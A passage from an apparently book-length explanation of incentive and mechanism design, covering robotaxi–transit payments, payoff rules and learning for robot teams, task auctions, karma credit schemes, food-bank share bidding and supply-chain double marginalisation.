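Li and colleagues applied this to Manhattan, using taxi trip records, a road map and the subway timetable. The company chooses fares, routes and the movement of empty cars, the agency chooses train frequencies, and travellers choose between the two services by the logit rule. The target is a low combined cost of travel time and operations. The researchers could not calculate the company's best alternative exactly, so they calculated an upper limit on the profit it could bring. In the model, a payment based on that limit is certain to be large enough.

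When both operators abandoned the target for their most profitable alternatives, the combined cost rose by 6% to 7% in light traffic and 34% in heavy traffic. The payment needed to keep them at the target was highest when traffic was lightest or heaviest. In light traffic, the company wanted higher fares than the target and the agency wanted to run more trains than necessary. In heavy traffic, the company wanted more riders than the roads could comfortably carry, and the agency wanted to run too few trains.

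The last few percent of efficiency were expensive. In light traffic, moving from a plan about 5% worse than the best possible to the most efficient plan tested multiplied the payment by 4.6. In heavy traffic, the payment rose by half. In light and moderate traffic, the cheapest plan was 7% to 8% worse than the best, and even less efficient plans cost more.

The city would have to verify vehicle movements, trips and train frequencies, much as cities already do when they pay bus operators according to the service provided. Finding out what each operator would otherwise earn is harder. The model assumes the city knows this, but a company that expects compensation for lost profit has a reason to exaggerate the loss. The scheme also pays a company more when its market power would let it earn more by departing from the plan, whereas a penalty makes the company bear the cost.

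## Robot teams: designing payoffs so that local choices serve the group

A city has to pay or fine a robotaxi company to change its behaviour, but an engineer who builds a team of robots can choose each robot's payoff directly. Robots with a single owner don't strictly need separate payoffs, because a central computer could work out the best plan and send each robot its orders, which is roughly how large warehouses operate. But the computer would need current information from every robot and a reliable link to each. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives the example of drones that monitor the edge of a wildfire, each with its own view of the ground and little information about its neighbours.

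Chapman, in *Control of large distributed systems using games with pure strategy nash equilibria* (2009), lists four requirements for a method of controlling a large distributed system. The method should find good solutions, cope with parts that fail or join, require little communication, and need only a feasible amount of computation. A drone with its own payoff needs to know only which places it can watch and how many others are watching them. If one drone crashes, the payoff for watching its area rises, and a neighbour can take over without orders.

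The engineer chooses a payoff for each agent and a learning rule (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019, *When Smoothness is Not Enough*). The payoffs determine which combinations of actions are equilibria. The learning rule determines how each robot revises its action, and therefore whether the team reaches an equilibrium, which one, and how fast.

### Two robots and two sites

Suppose robot 1 can watch site A or site B, and robot 2 can watch site A or stay idle. Each site is worth 1 to the team if at least one robot watches it, and a second robot at the same site adds nothing. The engineer could pay each robot its marginal contribution, meaning the value the team would lose without it, or split each site's value equally among the robots there:

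| Robot 1, robot 2 | Value to the team | Payoffs under marginal contribution | Payoffs under equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, idle | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B, idle | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A, A | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| B, A | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each robot's payoff is its marginal contribution, "robot 1 at A, robot 2 idle" is an equilibrium. Robot 1 would also get 1 at B, so moving would not raise its payoff, and robot 2 would add nothing by working at A. In this equilibrium, the team achieves half of what it could.

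Equal split removes this trap. Robot 2 now earns 1/2 by joining robot 1 at A. Robot 1's payoff then falls to 1/2, so it moves to B, where it earns 1.

But equal split can also leave the team with a poor result. For example, ten robots might each choose between a large site worth 1, which they can all reach, and a small site worth 0.1 that no other robot can reach. If all ten watch the large site, each earns 0.1 and none gains by leaving. The team gets 1, but it would get 1.9 if one robot watched the large site and the other nine watched their small ones. Rewarding each robot for its marginal contribution prevents this, because a robot sharing the large site then earns nothing and gains 0.1 by leaving.

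### How the robots reach an equilibrium

Under the simplest learning rule, best response, robots take turns and each picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation – Part II*, describe a version with a fixed order of turns. This process always ends at an equilibrium, for the reason Rosenthal gave for drivers. If the payoff at each site depends only on how many robots are there, the team is playing a potential game. Since payoffs here are benefits rather than costs, every improving switch raises the potential.

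Under the marginal contribution rule, a robot's payoff is the team's value with the robot minus the team's value without it. The robot's action does not affect the second amount, so a switch that raises its payoff by 0.3 also raises the team's value by 0.3. The team's value is therefore the potential. The rewards that penalized learning vehicles for the delay they caused used a similar subtraction. Best response never lowers the team's value, but it can stop at the trap in the example, where neither robot can improve the outcome alone.

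Log-linear learning adds deliberate mistakes. One robot at a time, chosen at random, revises its action while the others keep theirs. If action a would pay it U(a), it picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(β·U(b))

This is the quantal response formula from the route-choice experiments, with β in place of λ. The engineer sets β instead of estimating it from people's behaviour, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

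The rule's advantage is its long-run behaviour in potential games. Take two combinations of actions that differ only in what one robot does. When that robot revises, it is exp(β·d) times as likely to pick the action that pays d more, and the potential also differs by d. Moves in the two directions therefore balance when the team spends exp(β·d) times as long in the better combination. The share of time the team spends in combination s is

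exp(β·Φ(s)) / sum over all combinations s′ of exp(β·Φ(s′))

where Φ is the potential. In the two-robot example with marginal contribution, the team spends 48% of its time at the optimum if β = 1, 87% if β = 3 and 98% if β = 5. At the trap, robot 2 earns zero whether it idles or joins robot 1, so it joins half the time it revises, and robot 1 then has a reason to move to B.

Other traps are much harder to leave. Suppose two robots carrying a long load must pick the same door. Each earns 2 if both use the wide door, 1 if both use the narrow one, and nothing if they disagree. At β = 5, they spend 99.3% of their time at the wide door in the long run. But if they start at the narrow one, a robot tries the other door in only about one in 150 revisions. Raising β to 10 increases the long-run share to more than 99.99%, but a robot at the narrow door then tries the other in only one in 22,000 revisions.

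Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove an upper limit on how long log-linear learning takes to get close to the highest potential. The limit generally grows exponentially with the number of robots, but only polynomially if the robots are interchangeable. Finding the best combination of actions in an arbitrary potential game is NP-hard, so a learning rule that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. The researchers also prove that the method tolerates small errors in the payoffs, and that a robot can compare only two actions at each revision, instead of all of them.

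*Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) considers robots that fall into a few groups, with the same options and payoffs within each group. It changes how often robots revise their actions, so that a robot revises more often when few others in its group are taking the same action. For a fixed number of groups, the time to get close to the highest potential then grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, even if robots slowly join and leave. The limit on this time still grows exponentially with the number of groups and actions, so the method suits a large fleet of a few standard models better than a team in which every robot is different.

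Robots can also learn to predict one another. In fictitious play, each robot uses past observations to estimate how likely the others are to take each action, then chooses its best reply. The ordinary version adapts slowly because it assumes that the others' strategies never change. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (Smyrnakis and Veres, 2016) tracks changing strategies with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy observations. Smyrnakis and Veres proved that their version reaches an equilibrium in potential games, and tested it in simulations, including a warehouse patrol and two robots carrying a heavy object along a corridor.

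### Computing the worst equilibrium

An engineer who cannot predict which equilibrium a robot team will reach can still choose payoffs that give the best possible price of anarchy. Here, the price of anarchy is the team's total benefit in its worst equilibrium divided by the highest total benefit it could achieve, so higher is better.

The engineer may have to choose the payoff rule before knowing where the robots will work. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, therefore look for a guarantee that holds for every possible set of sites, values and options. If j robots use a site worth v, the team gets v·w(j) and each robot there earns v·f(j). The task determines w, and the engineer chooses f. In the coverage problem, w(j) is always 1. If each robot spots an intruder with probability p, w(j) is 1 − (1 − p)^j.

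There are infinitely many possible layouts, but the researchers reduce them to a manageable calculation:

1. Keep only two options for each robot, its action at the worst equilibrium and its action at the optimum. Removing the others does not change the ratio between the two outcomes.
2. Sort the sites by three counts. At a given site, a robots are there only at the equilibrium, b only at the optimum, and x at both. Let θ(a, x, b) be the total value of the sites with those counts.
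3. Replace the condition that no robot gains by switching to its optimal action with a weaker one, that the robots' separate gains add up to no more than zero. The researchers prove that this does not change the answer.
4. Scale the values so that the equilibrium is worth 1 to the team, and find the largest possible value of the optimum.

This gives a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

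maximise the sum of w(b + x)·θ(a, x, b)

subject to: sum of w(a + x)·θ(a, x, b) = 1

and: sum of [a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1)]·θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0

with no θ below zero. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum.

The two-robot trap is one solution of the program. Robot 1 is at A only in the equilibrium, and robot 2 is there only in the optimum, so A has counts (1, 0, 1). B has counts (0, 0, 1). Under marginal contribution, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0, so A contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the last condition and B contributes −1. The sum is zero, which the condition allows, and the optimum is worth 2. With equal split, f(2) = 1/2, so the sum is −1/2 and this layout is not a solution.

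Every linear program has a dual, a second form with the same answer. Here the dual has only two unknowns. The problem stays linear even when the researchers treat f as an unknown too, so a program with n + 1 unknowns finds the best payoff rule for n robots. For 100 robots, the program has about 20,000 constraints, which a computer can handle easily.

For coverage, the best rule for a large team is

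f(j) = (j − 1)!/(e − 1) · [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)]

where e ≈ 2.718. A robot alone at a site earns its full value. Two robots earn 41.8% each, three earn 25.4% each and four earn 18.0% each. Every equilibrium is then worth at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or 63%. Equal split and marginal contribution each guarantee only half. Giving every robot the team's whole value as its payoff also guarantees only half, so a robot that pursues the team's goal directly can do worse than one with a well-chosen local score.

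Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that 1 − 1/e is also the best guarantee that any fast central algorithm can give when all robots have the same options, unless P = NP. Letting robots decide separately therefore does not lower the team's worst-case guarantee in this setting, although a central planner may do better on a particular layout.

An older method, smoothness, would have led the engineer to equal split, because it applies only when the payoffs add up to no more than the team's value and gives its best bound when they equal that value. Under the optimised rule, two robots that share a site together earn only 83.6% of its value. This would matter if they were dividing real money, but it makes no difference when the payoffs are scores in software. Chandan and colleagues extend the linear-program method to broader kinds of equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise, and to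 tolls and rebates for drivers.

### Protecting against the worst can rule out the best

In the game with ten robots, the optimised rule avoids the worst outcome but makes the optimum unstable. A sixth robot at the large site earns 0.113, more than the 0.1 it would earn at its own small site, while a seventh would earn only 0.095. So at every equilibrium, six robots watch the large site and four watch small ones. The team gets 1.4, better than the 1 it could get under equal split but worse than the 1.9 that marginal contribution produces.

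Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when each robot knows only the sites it can use and how many robots are at them. They compare the price of anarchy with the price of stability, which is the value of the best equilibrium divided by the optimum. For rules that never pay a robot more when a site gets more crowded, their formulas give these guarantees for large teams:

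| Payoff to each of 1, 2, 3 … robots at a site worth 1 | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 … (marginal contribution) | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0.333, 0 … | 60% | 75% |
| 1, 0.418, 0.254 … (best for the worst case) | 63% | 63% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.333 … (equal split) | 50% | 50% |

Which payoff rule to choose therefore depends on the learning rule. If the robots have time for log-linear learning, marginal contribution is attractive because the team will spend most of its time at the optimum. If they use best response and must act soon, the optimised rule is safer because they could stop at any equilibrium.

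A little more information removes the conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues have each robot compare two sites. The first is the most valuable site it could cover that no other robot is covering. The second is the most valuable uncovered site open to it or to any robot linked to it through a chain of shared options. If the first is worth at least as much as the second, the robot's payoff is its marginal contribution. Otherwise, the optimised rule sets its payoff. The worst equilibrium still achieves at least 63% of the optimal value, and the optimal allocation is always an equilibrium.

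### Robots that cannot see one another

These guarantees assume that a robot can count the other robots at the sites it might use. Smoke, distance or a broken radio can prevent that. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extended the linear program to teams in which each robot observes only some of the others. For coverage problems, the paper proved that if even one robot cannot see one other robot, no payoff rule of this kind can guarantee more than half the optimum.

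For example, robot 1 can watch site A or site B, each worth 1, while robot 2 can only watch A. If robot 1 cannot see robot 2, both sites look empty and offer it the same payoff, so it may stay at A, where it adds nothing because robot 2 is already there. Changing the payoff for sharing a site would not help, because robot 1 does not know it is sharing.

The guarantee gets worse as more robots lose sight of the rest. In a team of ten, it is one half if one robot cannot see any others, one third if two cannot, and one quarter if three cannot, assuming the other robots still see everyone. Marginal contribution achieves these limits. It also guarantees one half when many robots cannot see some of the others, as long as at least one robot in every pair can see the other.

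The result is different when robots are more valuable together, for example when several must push a heavy load. If j robots at a site produce j² times its value, ten robots at one site worth 1 produce 100, while ten at separate sites of the same value produce 10. None of the separated robots gains by moving alone to an empty site, even if all ten should meet there. Singh and Brown prove that no payoff rule can guarantee more than 10% of the optimum in this case, whatever the robots can see. A payoff equal to the site's basic value, regardless of what the other robots do, already gives the best possible guarantee, so losing communication does not reduce it.

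Their results cover only equilibria in which no robot randomises, and no such equilibrium exists for some combinations of payoffs and missing links. When one does exist, the loss may be smaller than the guarantee suggests. In calculations for problems with diminishing returns, the rule optimised for full information stayed close to the best possible even after some robots could no longer observe the others.

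### Auctions for tasks

Robots that can exchange messages can divide up tasks by auction instead. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009, the robots run the auction without an auctioneer. Each robot alternates between choosing a list of tasks, called a bundle, and comparing bids with its neighbours.

Suppose robots P and Q can each take up to two of three tasks. A task earns its full score if the robot does it first and half if it comes second:

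| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot P | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Robot Q | 18 | 6 | 12 |

The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each robot adds the task that raises its total score most, bids the amount of the increase, and repeats. P takes X with a bid of 20, then Y with a bid of 9. Q takes X with a bid of 18, then Z with a bid of 6.
2. The robots exchange their bids, and P wins X by 20 to 18.
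3. Q drops X and everything it added afterwards, because its bid of 6 for Z assumed that it would do X first.
4. Q builds a new bundle, considering only tasks where it can beat the highest known bid. It takes Z again, now with a bid of 12. It would bid only 3 for Y as a second task, so P keeps Y.
5. The robots exchange bids again, find no conflict and start work.

In a larger team, robots pass on the highest bids they have heard, with the winners' names and the time of the information, until they all agree. The result in this example is worth 41. The best assignment, in which P does Y while Q does X and then Z, is worth 42, but the algorithm misses it because P takes its highest-value task first. If having more tasks never makes another task more valuable to a robot, and the robots' information is accurate, the result is worth at least half as much as the best assignment.

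Marginal contribution gives the same guarantee for coverage. The auction requires messages to reach the whole team and ends with one robot assigned to each task, whereas robots with designed payoffs can act on what they observe, though they may have to try several actions before they settle.

### When the bidders are separate firms

P and Q bid honestly because they are programmed to. But a haulage company can choose its bids in its own interest, and it will not join an auction that lowers its profit. It may also refuse to reveal its customers and routes. An auction between firms therefore needs payments that make joining worthwhile, and its design must take false bids into account.

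Los, Schulte and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale collaborative vehicle routing*, simulated a platform where carriers pass delivery orders to one another. The holder of an order auctions it, other carriers work out what the extra trip would cost them, and the lowest bidder takes the order and is paid its bid. Using data from more than 12,000 real orders, they found that cooperation among 1,000 carriers cut travel costs by up to 77%. These were very small operators, with at most two orders each on average, because no test had more than 2,000 orders. Carriers with full lorries and well-planned routes would have less to gain.

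Auctioning orders one by one can miss good combinations. Suppose two neighbouring orders pay $60 each, and serving either one alone costs any carrier $100 because both orders are far away. No carrier wants just one, but if serving both costs $110, a carrier earns $10 by taking the pair. Small bundles like this reduced travel costs by up to a further 13% in the tests with 1,000 carriers.

Los and colleagues also found that a carrier could sometimes profit at the group's expense by misstating its costs, although it was not easy to know when. The winner is paid what it bid, so a carrier with no close rival has a reason to ask for more than the trip costs. In the corridor auction described earlier, the winner paid the other robot's bid, which removed the reason to lie. That payment rule is much harder to extend to thousands of connected delivery orders, because the value of one order depends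 on which others a carrier wins.

### Traffic in robot warehouses

The largest robot teams rely on central control. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses by 2025, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics. On storage floors they carry shelves to people who pick or stow items, and on sorting floors they take packages to chutes for different destinations. A central coordinator assigns tasks to the robots, so they don't bid for work or choose where they would be most useful.

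Centrally controlled robots can still get congested because they share the floor. Shelves leave narrow paths on storage floors, and a rush of packages for a few destinations can crowd the area around the chutes for those destinations. The paper describes congestion, deadlocks and stop-and-go waves that emerge from interactions between hundreds of robots. A planner that assigns each robot a short route without accounting for where the others will be can therefore cause the same kind of delay as drivers who choose their own routes.

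Amazon measures the delay by comparing actual travel time with the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If a trip takes 100 seconds instead of 80, the congestion delay is 20%. The company trained four models on records of robot movements, and tested how well they predicted the next 60 seconds on seven warehouse floors whose data it had kept out of training:

| Model | What it uses | Size (million parameters) | Error in congestion delay |
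|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 97 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Individual robots and the whole floor | 840 | 9.6% |
| Graph-floor | Links between robots and places on the floor | 13 | 14.2% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a grid of pixels | 900 | 186.6% |

The errors are relative, so an error of 3.4% on a true delay of 20% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. Amazon intends to use such models to forecast congestion, choose routes and reschedule work before a jam forms. The tests measure prediction accuracy, so they do not show how much time better planning would save.

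The most accurate model overall used only each robot's surroundings. This suggests that nearby robots account for much of what a robot does next, which is encouraging for designs that rely on local information. But the models also differed in size and in how much data Amazon used to train them, and robots that follow central orders may behave more predictably than robots that choose their own tasks. The evidence for designed payoffs still comes mainly from proofs and simulations, and the case for them is strongest for teams like the wildfire drones, which cannot rely on a central computer.

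## Sharing a scarce resource repeatedly without money

An engineer can program a robot to report its needs honestly, but people who share a fast lane, a charging station or a computing cluster have reasons to exaggerate theirs, because those needs change from day to day and nobody else can observe them.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem by Hylland that leaves little room to avoid this problem when the operator allocates only once and without money. Suppose a rule always makes honesty each user's best strategy, and never picks an allocation if another would help someone and hurt nobody. With three or more possible allocations, such a rule amounts to choosing a user at random and giving that user first pick.

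Tolls give drivers a reason to reveal how urgent their trips are, but they favour those with more money, and some American drivers call toll lanes "Lexus lanes". A city could instead give drivers free credits that they could sell to one another. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* that this would pay those who give way but still leave wealthy drivers with an advantage.

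When people share a resource repeatedly, those who give way can also be rewarded with access later. The simplest version is turn-taking, which fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, use to share inshore fishing grounds. It is fair, but a person's turn may come on a day when it is of little value to them.

Tokens let users choose which day to use a shared resource. Suppose a fast lane has room for half of all drivers on each of two days. Each day, every driver has an even chance of being urgent, when the lane is worth 5, or calm, when it is worth 1. Each driver gets one token, good for one entry, and a lottery allocates places if too many drivers use their tokens on the same day. If the others use their tokens on the first day only when urgent, a calm driver who waits is sure of a place on the second day, worth 3 on average, instead of 1 now. If everyone else saves their token for the second day, a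 calm driver who waits has only a half chance of a place, but that is still worth 1.5 on average. A calm driver therefore does best to be honest and wait, whatever the others do. This holds whenever the lane is worth more than three times as much to an urgent driver as to a calm one.

Over a longer period, the operator has to know how often people will have urgent trips to issue the right number of tokens. A driver who wastes tokens early cannot make up for it, and the operator has to issue new tokens when the period ends.

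### How karma changes hands

Karma mechanisms replace the fixed budget with credits that circulate:

1. Every user starts with the same number of credits, called karma, which nobody can buy or sell.
2. When two users want the same resource, each submits a sealed bid of no more than their own balance.
3. The higher bidder gets the resource and pays the bid. The other pays nothing. A coin toss settles ties.
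4. The system shares the payments equally among the users, so the total number of credits stays the same.
5. Users carry their new balances into the next round.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, illustrate this with three cars that meet at junctions. Suppose other cars meet elsewhere at the same time, every winner pays 6, and the system divides the payments among the cars taking part, so that each gets 3 back:

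| Encounter | Urgent car | Calm car | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has 9, bids 6 and goes first | B has 9, bids 2 | A 6, B 12 |
| 2 | B has 12, bids 6 and goes first | C has 9, bids 3 | B 9, C 12 |
| 3 | C has 12, bids 6 and goes first | A has 6, bids 1 | C 9, A 9 |

All three cars end with the 9 credits they started with. Each has gone first once when urgent and given way once when calm. If going first is worth 5 to an urgent car and 1 to a calm one, the three gain 15 in total, whereas coin tosses would have given them 9 on average.

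### Why credits keep their value

Karma buys nothing outside the system. It has value because it helps a user win later, and because the supply is fixed. Let V(u, k) be what a user with urgency u and k credits can expect to gain from now on. A user who bids b expects

u · P(win with b) + α · E[V(u′, k′)]

where E denotes an average over what might happen, u′ and k′ are the user's urgency and credits at the next encounter, and α, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A higher bid raises the first term but tends to lower the second. A ride-hailing driver faces a similar choice between a trip's pay and where it ends.

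The best bid also depends on what others bid. A stationary Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in bidding policies at which the share of users with each combination of urgency and credits stays constant from round to round. Individual balances still change, but a given bid always has the same chance of winning, so users need to consider only their own urgency and balance. Elokda and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in a large population if the average balance stays constant. They leave open whether there is only one, and whether people who learn from experience would reach it.

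At α = 0, users bid everything they have, so their bids reflect their balances, not their urgency. Patient users keep some credits in reserve so that they can bid when their need is urgent. In the settings of the experiment described below, the equilibrium at α = 0.98 achieves more than 99% of the possible benefit. The remainder is lost because some urgent users have run out of credits.

When users are perfectly patient (α = 1), they bid a single credit when urgent and nothing otherwise, however many credits they have. The total benefit remains high, but urgent users often have no credits, and access becomes much less even.

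### Four hundred people bidding

Elokda and colleagues recruited 400 people for their experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each started with 9 credits and could hold up to 18. In each round, the computer paired them at random and told each their own urgency level. Winning raised a player's score by their urgency level, and higher scores earned more money.

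Half the groups had frequent, moderate urgency (5 in half of all rounds, otherwise 1). The other half had rare, high urgency (9 in a quarter of rounds, otherwise 1). Within each half, some groups could bid any amount up to their balance, and others could bid only zero or half of it. The average gains over the score expected from random allocation were:

| | Two bid levels | Free bidding | If the more urgent user always won |
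|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate urgency | 5.1% | 5.4% | 33% |
| Rare, high urgency | 10.7% | 8.3% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, but they achieved only about a sixth to a fifth of the possible gain. The difference between the two kinds of bidding was not statistically significant.

The finding that karma helped 90% of participants comes from ranking them by their gains and comparing each tenth with the same tenth in simulations of random allocation. The top nine tenths all did better with karma, though some participants in them still fell short of their own expected score. In the second-lowest tenth, the median participant fell 13% short, compared with an average shortfall of 20% for that tenth under random allocation. The lowest tenth did worse than under random allocation, mainly because it contained most of the 23 people who dropped out, for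 whom the computer bid zero. Without the dropouts, it did about as well.

Participants departed from the equilibrium mainly by bidding too much when urgency was low. The median bid was 3 at low urgency and 4 at high urgency, so bids were a poor guide to who needed the resource. Overbidding at low urgency does not explain the whole shortfall, since much of the bidding looked random and several of the top scorers also overbid. Bidding too little at high urgency was more clearly harmful.

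People whose bids differed from the equilibrium by an average of one credit got nearly the full equilibrium gain, and those who were off by two got about half. Even those who were off by three or four still gained something.

Practice within the session did not help much, as the median gain was 11% in the first half and 12% in the second. But when 28 graduate students from a game theory class played the version with moderate urgency and free bidding, their median gain was 37%, close to the equilibrium level, compared with 13% for the online participants. Training in game theory may therefore matter a great deal, but few commuters have it.

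Turn-taking would have produced about the same average score as random allocation, since it also ignores urgency, but with smaller differences between people. Fixed tokens are a stronger alternative to karma. The researchers simulated a token scheme whose users reported urgency as honestly as they could. Even when it issued about half or twice the right number of tokens, it achieved about half the possible gain, more than the online participants managed with karma. Simulated honest users have an advantage over real people, but real people have also done well with tokens. In a 2012 experiment by Engelmann and Grimm, participants had 20 tokens for 40 rounds, exactly matching how often their needs were urgent, and came close to the best possible result. Tokens may be the better choice if a scheme has a fixed end date and the operator knows roughly how often people's needs are urgent.

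### Food banks that bid for truckloads

The closest real use of karma is at Feeding America, which distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the system, which Prendergast helped design. Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue. The one at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and lost its place even if it refused. Feeding America knew little about what each food bank already had, and offered the Idaho Food Bank potatoes when its warehouse was full of them.

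Food banks now bid for this food with shares, a currency they can't spend on anything else. Bidding closes twice each weekday. Winners spend the shares they bid, and every night Feeding America returns the spent shares to the food banks in proportion to need, measured roughly by the number of poor people in each area. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest. A food bank can also bid as low as −2,000 shares, which lets it earn shares by collecting food that nobody wants.

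Feeding America's queue treated all pounds of food alike, but when food banks began buying food with shares, large differences in value quickly became clear. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks that were short of everything could get large amounts of the food that sold for few shares, while those with plenty of staples bought a little cereal or pasta, or saved their shares.

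*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Collecting food from closer donors saved another $16 million a year. Donors also gave over 100 million more pounds of food, though the auctions may not have caused all of that increase.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann fitted a model to individual bids from 2014 to 2017 and found a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, with about 88% of food banks better off than under the queue. *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design* (Altmann, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the gain at 17.1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Altmann attributes 48% of the gain in the later version to offering many loads at once and 36% to letting food banks signal how much they want each load. A charging station with one free socket could offer only the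 second benefit.

The system was still in daily use in November 2025. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost one of baby formula, which was scarce during a government shutdown. A New York food bank won the formula for 40,000 shares, and spent more on formula that day than the Missouri food bank had in its account. A food bank's bid therefore depends on its balance as well as its need.

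Prendergast gives two main reasons why the system works. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares does not have to wait long for something it wants. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, which gives them a reason to save.

### Who might lose, and who might cheat

Someone who is always in a hurry gains little from karma, because they have no calm days on which to save it. Elokda and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for a population in which a tenth of users were urgent 50% of the time and the rest were urgent 10% of the time. The often-urgent users won 44% of their encounters and the others won 51%. If a planner had known everyone's urgency and always served the most urgent, the often-urgent users would have won 68%.

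This protects other users from people who merely claim their need is urgent, but it fails people with a real and constant need, such as emergency carers. The operator could give carers a larger share of the redistributed credits, as Feeding America does for poorer areas, but would then have to check who qualifies.

Patient users can also build up large balances. When half the users in the model were patient (α = 0.99) and half were not (α = 0.7), the patient half accumulated far more karma and won somewhat more often. A tax of 0.005k² credits on a balance of k removed most of the difference. It takes half a credit from a user with 10 credits but 8 from a user with 40. The tax has worked only in calculations, but Feeding America already limits balances in practice, giving a food bank with 200,000 shares no more until it spends some.

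A user who is about to leave has no reason to save karma. The experiment found no sign that its approaching end reduced gains overall, but all its participants stayed for the same 50 rounds unless they dropped out. Karma could work much worse at a motorway charging station, where most drivers may never return. Sharing karma payments among all users reduces this problem. In the model, sharing did better at every level of patience than having the winner pay the loser directly, especially when users were impatient.

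The experiment did not test newcomers or duplicate accounts. It had fixed groups, equal starting balances and only one participant per local network. If newcomers received the average balance, people who had spent their credits could leave and rejoin to get more. If newcomers started with nothing, they would have to give way at first. In the three-car example, they would need three rounds to reach 9 credits.

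A user could open a second account to collect redistributed credits while using the first. A ban on trading would not prevent this, because the user could switch between accounts. Linking each account to a registered vehicle would make cheating harder. If winners gave credits directly to losers, idle accounts would receive nothing, but that rule works worse for impatient users. Feeding America avoids the problem because its members are known organisations.

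Frequent bidding could also be a burden. Participants in the experiment had ten seconds to bid, and active ones missed a deadline to bid or confirm a result in about 10% of rounds. Since two bid levels worked about as well as free bidding, an app could ask only whether the user is in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues suggest that software could then choose the bid, but they have not tested this with people. Food banks have let Feeding America bid for them only when a director was on holiday. Commuters may want more help, because they might face an auction at every junction, while bidding for a truckload is part of a food bank manager's job.

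The operator must also decide what people can spend their karma credits on. If the same credits worked for both roads and electricity, people could give up whichever they needed less. Elokda and colleagues prove that no user would be worse off at an equilibrium of the combined system, if one exists, than with separate credits for each resource. They also warn that some poor households might accept colder homes in exchange for faster journeys, and that the model leaves out the long-term harm to their health.

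## Supply chains run by people: margins, shortages and amplified orders

Companies in a supply chain pay one another for everything, but they can still end up worse off than if they had planned together. If each company adds its own profit margin, the chain charges too much and sells too little. Better information does not fix this, because it happens even when every company knows exactly what customers will buy. Information does play a large part in the bullwhip effect, a separate failure in which order swings grow from one company to the next.

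### Two margins on one product

Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and 100 − p people will buy it at a price of p dollars. A single firm that makes and sells it earns (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of $60. The firm sells 40 units and earns $1,600.

Now suppose a supplier makes the product and a separate retailer sells it. If the supplier charges w per unit, the retailer earns (p − w)(100 − p). Its best price is (100 + w)/2, at which it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The supplier expects this and chooses w = 60, which maximizes its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The retailer then charges $80 and sells only 20 units.

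| | Retail price | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Retailer's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $60 | 40 | – | – | $1,600 |
| Separate firms, wholesale price $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Separate firms sharing revenue | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |

Economists call this double marginalisation. A retailer that raises its price ignores the $40 the supplier loses on each lost sale, much as a driver ignores the delay to other drivers. Together, the two companies earn three quarters of what a single firm would, so the price of anarchy is 0.75. Half of the customers go without the product, and the rest pay $20 more.

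Under the revenue-sharing contract in the last row of the table, the retailer keeps half of the sale price and pays the supplier $10 a unit. It therefore earns p/2 − 10 on each unit, half of the chain's margin of p − 20, so the price that is best for the retailer is also best for the chain. The supplier loses $10 on each unit it delivers but receives $30 when the retailer sells it.

On these terms the supplier earns no more than before, so it has no reason to agree. If the retailer keeps 40% of the revenue and pays $8 a unit, the supplier earns $960 and the retailer $640, and both gain. Both also gain if the retailer keeps any share s between 25% and 50% and pays a wholesale price of 20s dollars. The supplier also needs a way to check the retailer's sales.

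A two-part tariff avoids that check. The supplier sells at its cost of $20 and charges a fixed fee. The retailer then sets the same price as a single firm would, and both companies gain if the fee is between $800 and $1,200.

### Why people gain less from these contracts

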